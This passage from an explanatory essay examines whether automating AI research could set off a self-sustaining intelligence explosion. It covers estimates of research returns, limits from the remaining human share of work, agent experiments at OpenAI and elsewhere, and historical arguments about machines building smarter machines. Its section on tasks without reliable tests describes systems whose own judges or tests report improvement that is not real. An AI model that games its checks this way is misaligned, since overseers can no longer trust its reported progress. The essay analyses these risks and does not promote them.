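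Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress would speed up. Averaging the results for the three fields, they get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Assuming that efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, they calculate that its growth rate would be ten times as high after about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

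The timing is less certain than the estimate of r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, as if researchers helped one another far more than they duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If the ratio is right but λ is 0.6, the growth rate would take about three years to rise tenfold, twice as long as in the published calculation. That would still be an extraordinary acceleration, but it would leave much more time for something else to interrupt it.

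A more basic worry is that Jones designed his equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and modellers are now applying it to a workforce that could grow a hundredfold in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much additional researchers can achieve, but its extra terms are even harder to estimate.

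*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed the same. But Cunningham and colleagues cite that report, along with the work of Erdil and his co-authors, as finding that AI progress would not sustain its own acceleration "without additional feedback loops". The two statements are consistent. If the number of human researchers stayed constant, progress would slow down because β is above zero. If AI systems did the research and grew in number as they improved, progress could still speed up because λ might be larger than β.

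The same distinction applies to a more pessimistic analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026). According to Noahpinion's summary, they show that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

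A higher β does lower r, so their conclusion is right about the direction of the effect. But nearly everybody in this debate already assumes β is above zero, including Chan and colleagues, whose figure of 1.01 is high. The rising price is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies paid more to hire more people and buy more chips. In the loop Chan and colleagues describe, the additional workers come from better software running on chips the company already owns, so research effort could grow without higher spending.

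None of these estimates is strong evidence on its own. Most of the central values for separate fields are above 1, so it is hard to dismiss self-sustaining acceleration just because ideas get harder to find. The estimate from OpenAI's records is so close to 1 that a modest error in any input would move it to the other side of 1. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI workers also need more compute for experiments as their numbers grow, the effective returns shrink to about a third of their size, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

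### The scale of capability

All of these calculations require a numerical measure of how good an AI system is, and the choice of measure affects what the progress looks like. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, giving 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Plotted directly, these values form a steep curve. If a researcher counts doublings instead, the same systems score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a straight line.

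Some widely used scales are close to logarithmic, so equal steps on the scale multiply the underlying quantity by about the same factor. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points higher than an opponent's is expected to score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is about 100 to one. Thorstad argued that the intelligence of AI systems grows more slowly than their computing power, citing chess as one example, where exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in rating. But each steady gain in rating multiplies the expected odds of winning by the same factor, so the programs' playing strength has also grown exponentially when measured by those odds.

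Bloom and colleagues use the opposite convention, counting as one idea whatever raises output by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth by definition. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on their paper, objects that exponential growth is an odd thing to expect. By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and had become over 30 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as many transistors to each unit of area as all the earlier ones together. It is hardly surprising that this takes 18 times as many researchers as a doubling did in the early 1970s. Each researcher had become almost two million times as productive, measured by transistors added.

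Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They write that in some ways a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their convention makes sense for living standards, which people usually compare in percentages and which have grown roughly exponentially for more than a century. But steady exponential growth is a demanding standard. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that an economy that only built more of the same machines would have to reinvest a growing share of its output to keep growing at the same rate, and would eventually need more than 100%.

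With AI, it is much less obvious what to count. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the score rises by a nearly constant amount, about 4.5 points, with each doubling of training compute. They assume that efficiency gains have the same effect as extra compute, so if efficiency doubles in a year, the index rises by about 4.5 points. In their calculations, however, they measure capability as the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the index. On that scale, the same year of progress makes the model about 90 times as capable.

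These figures don't show whether the model had become slightly better, twice as good or 90 times as good, but the feedback calculation doesn't require an answer. It depends on how much more research gets done when efficiency rises by a given amount. If capability rises 90-fold instead of twofold, each doubling of capability must contribute correspondingly less to research, and the two changes cancel out.

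Taken alone, the value of r depends on the scale of measurement. Chip density gives an r of about 5, but measuring transistor width instead would give about 2.5, because halving the width quadruples the number of transistors that fit in the same area. The rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1 holds only if doubling A also doubles the effective number of researchers. Efficiency in running a model fits that requirement well, since halving the compute each worker needs lets the same total compute run twice as many workers. But published estimates of r for AI use efficiency in training, which may produce smarter workers instead of more of them.

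Ho and Whitfill think this could bias the estimates either way. The feedback is stronger than estimated if small gains in intelligence make researchers much more productive, but it may be weaker if intelligence itself has grown far more slowly than efficiency.

A chart's scale can also make a slowdown look like an acceleration. In the earlier example with r = 0.75, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its starting value over ten doublings. But efficiency is then about 1,000 times as high, so the absolute gain each month is 256 times what it was at the start. A chart of efficiency would therefore curve steeply upwards, and the slowdown would be visible only on a chart of its logarithm, which would flatten out.

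## What human experts still contribute

The equation in which λ/β is decisive assumes that AI systems do all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can take as long as ever even when the number of AI workers grows a hundredfold. So the pace of research also depends on what experts can do that machines can't, and on how long that remains true.

### Tacit knowledge, research taste and judgement

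Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can't fully put into words, like riding a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea well known, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A few years later, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In AI research, an experienced engineer may notice in the first hours of a training run that something is wrong, well before finding the cause.

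Machines can sometimes learn a skill that is hard to write down. Programmers once had to state every rule themselves, but a neural network learns from examples. Strong Go players could never fully explain how they recognise a good position, yet DeepMind's programs learned to do it. AI companies also have plenty of examples to train on, because their staff work on computers and leave behind code, messages and records of experiments. These records contain less about the ideas that researchers rejected in conversation and never tried.

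Experts also judge which problems and experiments are worth the effort, an ability AI researchers call "research taste". It matters because large experiments are expensive. Suppose a laboratory has 200 proposals and enough chips to test ten a month. If better choices raise its success rate from one in ten to three in ten, it gets three successes a month instead of one, as many as it would get from three times as many chips at the old rate.

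Finally, an expert has to judge whether a result is sound. A new method can look better because the test questions leaked into the training data, because the researcher set up the old method badly, or because a small sample happened to favor it. The expert has to suspect such errors and know what further evidence would confirm or rule them out. A laboratory that accepts false results will build later work on them, and will do so faster if machines produce the results.

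### How the human share limits the pace

As in the earlier example of the 100-day project, the work people still do limits the speed of the whole project. Even if machines instantly do a share s of the work, measured by the time it used to take, the project still takes 1 − s of its old time, so it runs at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating 80% of the work makes it at most 5 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains.

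If the machines work k times as fast as people instead of instantly, the whole runs 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast.

| Machines' share of the work | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Machines instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

When machines are very fast, automating the last few per cent of the work matters most. Automating the first 80% makes the work five times as fast, and so does going from 95% to 99%, because each step cuts the human part to a fifth of what it was. When machines are only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% barely helps, because the machines' own speed is then the limit.

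In a feedback loop, the machines get faster with each generation. If people keep 1% of the work, progress can approach but not exceed 100 times its old speed, however fast the machines become. Progress would speed up once and then stop accelerating. If machines took over that last 1%, only other limits, such as the time experiments take, would remain.

Even so, research running 100 times as fast would fit a year of progress into four days. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, even with people still involved. So a small task that only humans can do isn't enough to support the incremental view. To keep the speed-up below fivefold, people would have to keep doing at least a fifth of the work.

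Checking the machines' work can also add to the human share. If machines take over 80% of a project but people spend another 10% of its original time on checks, the human share rises from 20% to 30% and the limit falls from 5 to 3.3. A company could move its programmers into choosing and judging experiments, but in a laboratory with a fixed staff this wouldn't raise the limit, because it is already built into the formula. Staff who used to spend 20% of their hours on judgement and now spend all of them on it can handle five times as many projects, provided the former programmers are good at it.

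In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how its own researchers use AI, OpenAI expected that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

### Two rejected papers

Most tests of whether AI can do research set a task that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and were under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked it to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

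One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a type of model that works on tables has changed in character. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the internet.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

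The papers were still poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders thought the agents' starting ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested the ideas on small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked, gave up quickly when the tests failed, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours. It never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

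The agents also had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. The reviews listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave both about equal weight.

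Kirgis and colleagues see a program that could reliably judge research as a way to train better AI researchers. But they had only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred those. The core team includes Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who defend the view of AI as a normal technology, and some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team disclosed this and published the reviews. It also repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better data set, but it spent all its money in about two days and made most of the same mistakes.

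The experiment is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering, and fair evidence that they were bad at running a project. It is less clear how much that weakness would hold back an AI company. A conference paper has to be original and convincing, while a company may be content with a method that lowers its training costs, even if no one finds it interesting. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

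### AI agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's data cover far more tasks, but outsiders can't check the data. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

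OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents. An AI system also decided whether each task had succeeded, at least for the September figures.

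Among the tasks a junior engineer might do, the agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Writing such code takes engineering skill more than research taste. People therefore still carry out some of the work as well as supplying ideas, contrary to the usual picture, and some of what they contribute may be ordinary programming that AI systems will soon learn.

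In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for unclear requests and faulty tools. He adds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that a model from early 2026 could handle 12-hour tasks and that tasks of several weeks could follow in 2027.

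Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure. Anthropic's number is for tasks the model completes half the time, on a test of tidy problems that a computer can score. The test also defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. He still finds a large gap after using an 80% success rate for both, so Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in a real laboratory.

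However, a laboratory may not need a success rate as high as 80%. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and a researcher runs it four times, at least one attempt will work 91% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. They often won't be, because an agent that misunderstands a request once may well misunderstand it again. The researcher also has to identify which attempt worked. An unreliable agent is very useful if that takes two minutes, but it may save no time if it takes two hours.

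OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who worked on the main stage of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on that stage had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are the recollections of a few employees, but they suggest that the human share of the ideas had begun to shrink in the main stage of training.

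*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, this means 60 people with the agents would get as much done as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The formula gives the same figure if machines instantly do 40% of the work. People are unreliable judges of such hypothetical trades, but 40% is far below the 80% or 95% that would bring a dramatic speed-up.

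Some of what humans contribute depends on authority rather than skill. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and it might keep that rule even if a machine could decide better. Such decisions need not slow research much. If approvals take two days of a 100-day project, speeding up the rest of the work could still make the project up to 50 times as fast.

### What AI researchers expect

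*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The 14 questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

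Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. Two participants said the difficulty lies instead in validating ideas, because AI systems can easily produce many but can't easily tell which are bad.

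A researcher at one of the companies thought that models would cross a threshold once they could evaluate their own answers. Human time, now a "very key constraint on progress", would then no longer be a constraint.

The split was mostly between companies and universities. People at the companies tended to see a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen of the interviews, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

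Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, and they have spent several years watching AI overcome predicted obstacles. They also have a financial interest in AI, and people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies. Academics told Field and colleagues that their profession rewards scepticism and that colleagues who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. So neither group's opinion is a very good guide to who is right. The sample was also not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations.

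The interviews are more useful for what the participants said would change their minds. The doctoral student wanted to see an AI system propose a new idea for the later stage of training and show that the idea works on a fairly large model. The student expected advances of this kind within a year or two. A year later, OpenAI's researchers described work with Codex that came closer to this than anything available at the time of the interviews, but people were still leading the work.

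### Evidence that machines can learn research judgement

Research taste may be easier to learn than its reputation suggests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two competing ideas from published AI papers had done better in experiments. They trained it on about 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching the literature. On questions about language processing, it chose correctly 64% of the time. Human experts scored 49% and, like models without this training, did no better than chance.

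This directly challenges the claim that experts can sense what will work. A laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair would pick the better one 64 times in 100 instead of about 50. However, somebody had already thought of both ideas and considered them worth publishing. A researcher faces a much longer list of options, which may not include the best one.

Another experiment was less favourable to AI. Si and colleagues had 43 researchers spend more than 100 hours each carrying out ideas that came from either a language model or human experts. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the model's ideas as more novel on paper. After the researchers tried the ideas out, ratings fell much further for the model's than for the experts'. The model had been better at producing ideas that read well, which evidently does not guarantee that they work.

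AI agents have had their clearest successes in research where a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several. In one, agents beat the best human results in speeding up the training of a small language model. In another, many agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, and did better than a limited human baseline. In these cases people had already chosen the question and how to measure success, and those choices are a large part of research judgement. But a person who has defined one such problem can set thousands of agents to work on it, so this judgement may take very little human time.

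OpenAI's staff rate its models highly as assistants. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Neither comparison involves the senior people who choose a project and decide when to drop it. Many OpenAI researchers still think people are better than the models at these decisions, but one of them had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

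### Chess as a precedent

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov helped to start a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to make it search deeper.

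Amateur chess players who worked with computer programs contributed by directing the programs and judging what they produced, even though they could not calculate better than the programs. AI researchers now claim similar skills for themselves. Over the next ten years or so, the chess programs improved until a person who overruled one would usually make the move worse. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use computers, nearly every game between top players now ends in a draw. The fact that people and machines do better together at some point is therefore weak evidence that they always will.

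The comparison with chess fails in some ways that favour human researchers. A chess or Go program can learn from millions of quick games, but it may take months to learn whether a research decision was right, and there is often no clear test of success. Chess also stays the same as players get stronger, while solving research problems leads to new ones, so examples of good past decisions become less relevant.

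People stopped being useful during a chess game, but they still improve the programs. Volunteers develop Stockfish, one of the strongest, by proposing changes to its code. A network of computers then plays thousands of games with and without each change to test whether it helps. This work is the part of chess that corresponds to AI research, and machines have not replaced people in it. But Stockfish's developers can use the results of these games to tell which of their ideas are good, so they need much less judgement than people whose results are harder to test.

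## Whether a system can build something smarter than itself

Even if AI systems took over everything human experts still do, there would still be the older objection that a maker can't put more into a thing than the maker has. René Descartes argued similarly in 1641 that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. If this principle held for intelligence, neither people nor machines could build a machine smarter than themselves.

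### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do.

Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines she knew about but did not rule out a machine that learns. He added that if any digital computer could think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have too, because it was a universal computer and could imitate the other machine if it had enough storage and speed.

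Another form of the objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out what his instructions would lead to. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Somebody can know all the rules of chess, for example, without knowing the best move.

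Turing also described how a maker might produce a mind without specifying its contents. He guessed that a program that could pass for a human in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. Sixty people would need fifty years to write it at his own rate of a thousand digits a day. So he proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it. The experimenter would see how well one machine learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, but he expected faster results because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. The maker then has to know how to build a learner and recognise a better one, which is much less than knowing everything the machine will learn.

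In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a program he had written could learn, with eight to ten hours of practice, to play checkers better than he could. He could not have given the program that skill directly, because he didn't have it himself.

Turing also compared minds to a nuclear reactor, as Yudkowsky did much later. He suggested that an idea presented to most human minds leads, on average, to less than one further idea, while in a few minds it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense. He called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it proved anything.

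### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann studied whether machines can build machines more complicated than themselves, and presented his theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. A factory is usually more complicated than its products, so a line of machines that build machines ought to get simpler at every step. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) notes that ordinary engineering still works this way. But some living things have had descendants far more complicated than themselves.

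Von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* describes a hypothetical automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can pick up and put together. It has a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a description of itself. The constructor follows this description to build a second constructor and copier, and the original copier then gives the new machine a copy of the description.

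If somebody adds the plan of another machine to the description, the automaton will build that machine as well, and its descendants will inherit the plan. An accidental change to the plan also passes to the next generation. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that such automata could therefore evolve into more complex ones. The constructor can build something more complicated than itself because the extra complexity is in the description.

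Von Neumann believed there was a critical size below which each generation would be simpler than the one before. Above that size, he said, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He had no exact definition of complexity, but described it as the potential to do things.

Von Neumann's argument answers the claim that a machine can't build one more complicated than itself, but it doesn't explain where better descriptions come from. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) points out that he left open what would make complexity increase. In one simulation of evolving programs, the researchers provided that pressure by rewarding programs for nine increasingly complex abilities.

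Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models. They suggest that to keep improving itself without outside help, a system must obtain and use an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that current models can do this fully. Lacking such a description could hold back a model that rewrites itself, but it is less of an obstacle to designing a successor, because human researchers have improved neural networks for years without knowing what most of the weights do.

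*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system can't reach a higher level of computational power by modifying itself a finite number of times. If these are the usual levels of computability theory, the weakest and strongest chess programs are at the same level. A machine could then become far smarter than any human without reaching the next level.

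### Evolution and self-play

Evolution is the clearest case of a maker less intelligent than its product. Natural selection understands nothing, yet it produced human brains, because variations that helped organisms leave more descendants became more common. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a maker can't give what it lacks.

Evolution took billions of years and tested vast numbers of organisms in the real world. The organisms it produced didn't improve the process that made them, since smarter apes did not have more useful mutations. Evolution is therefore much better evidence that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence than that each generation will speed up the next.

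Programs trained by self-play come closer to building something smarter than themselves. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human Go players without studying their games, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. Before each move in training, a search program used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won, which made the next search stronger.

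DeepMind rated the finished program at 5,185 when it could search, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first suggestion. At every stage, the system could therefore use extra computing power to play better than its network alone, then train the network to imitate the result, without needing a teacher stronger than itself.

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without becoming any better at designing Go programs. DeepMind's engineers wrote its learning procedure, which stayed the same throughout training, and the rules of Go determined whether it won each game.

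A program that mostly plays itself can also miss weaknesses that it never exploits. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for such weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, then learned the opponent's strategy and used it to beat a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

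### Why checking can make a system better

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, and search and self-play both take advantage of this. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, a person could divide it by each prime number in turn and would succeed on the 24th try. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can recognise correct solutions. If the attempts are independent, the system has about a 95% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 300 attempts. Developers can then train the system on the successful attempts. If this raises its success rate to 5%, it needs about 60 attempts for the same chance, and it can solve some harder problems. Chan and colleagues credit this kind of training with recent progress in mathematics and programming.

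The method depends heavily on how good the checker is. The table assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

A slightly unreliable checker is good enough when the problems are fairly easy for the system. On the hardest problems, which are beyond the system's present ability, most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong, and training on them may teach the system to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

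Researchers also dispute how much new ability this training creates. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after training on checkable problems. The trained models did better when they had one attempt at each problem. But with hundreds of attempts, the original models often solved more problems, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

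Greater reliability can still let a system do new things. If a task has 20 steps and the system gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, such training could let a system finish much longer projects.

Salvaggio accepts that training on verifiable answers explains much of the recent gain in programming and mathematics, but he objects to inferring that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Developing a successor also involves deciding what to work on, and no program can check whether that decision is right.

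### Tasks without a reliable test

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks the signals that can guide improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. Language models that review their reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse. When researchers had nine models revise literary translations in seven language pairs, the revisions improved fluency, style and terminology, but less consistently brought the meaning closer to the original.

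A model can't easily check an answer when it lacks the relevant fact. If it no longer has the year in which a minor poet was born, rereading its guess won't help. It might still detect an error if the guess implies that the poet published at the age of three.

A poor test can also make a system look as if it is improving when it isn't. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

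Judging research is especially relevant here. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that twelve leading models were systematically too optimistic about the soundness of 1,099 research proposals. A system with that bias could commit a laboratory to many projects that look promising but fail.

Without any outside check, training can make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of what they learned and eventually degenerate, a process called model collapse. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 passages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor cannot learn about it. Such losses build up over many generations, and common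 material replaces what was lost.

Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping real data in the mixture or checking what the model produces. A proof checker that rejects false proofs gives the model information it did not have, and so do the rules of Go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a theoretical result by Hector Zenil that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. Nobody has established how small that share can safely be. Model collapse is therefore an argument against a completely closed loop, which a sensible developer has no reason to run.

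Systems that set their own problems can fail subtly by producing more and more versions of the few kinds of problem that earn a reward. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so running more of them may add little variety.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

A mathematical proof would be the strictest check that a change is an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change would serve its goals better than continuing to search. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Such proofs are very hard to find for useful programs in a complicated world, and some good changes may have no proof.

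A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a further difficulty. Löb showed that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

A machine might be designed to act only when it can prove an action safe, and to hand over to a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor's future actions in advance, it would have to prove that any action those axioms prove safe really is safe, including actions it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this in general. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor's own successor would need still weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013.

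The theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor but doesn't stop the machine from building one. The machine could also accept strong evidence instead of proof, as engineers usually do. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, Yudkowsky expected that the precision required would slow the improvement of an AI system limited to provably safe changes, though the system's insight into its own design would speed it up. A less careful system would not have that delay.

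### Systems that have improved AI software

The working systems use tests instead of proofs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, people supply a program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, keeping the good ones to change further. It found a way to multiply certain pairs of 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

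AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the basic calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls AlphaEvolve the clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development. Gemini models had helped to speed up the training of Gemini models. But engineers chose the problem and how to score solutions, and the models that proposed the changes did not change during the search. The two percentages also imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

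Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. The system edits the code that turns a language model into a programming agent. It starts with one agent and builds up a collection. An agent from the collection examines records of its own failures, proposes a change to its code and produces a modified copy. If the copy can still edit programs, it joins the collection and can be modified in turn. Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to a line of development that looked unpromising at first.

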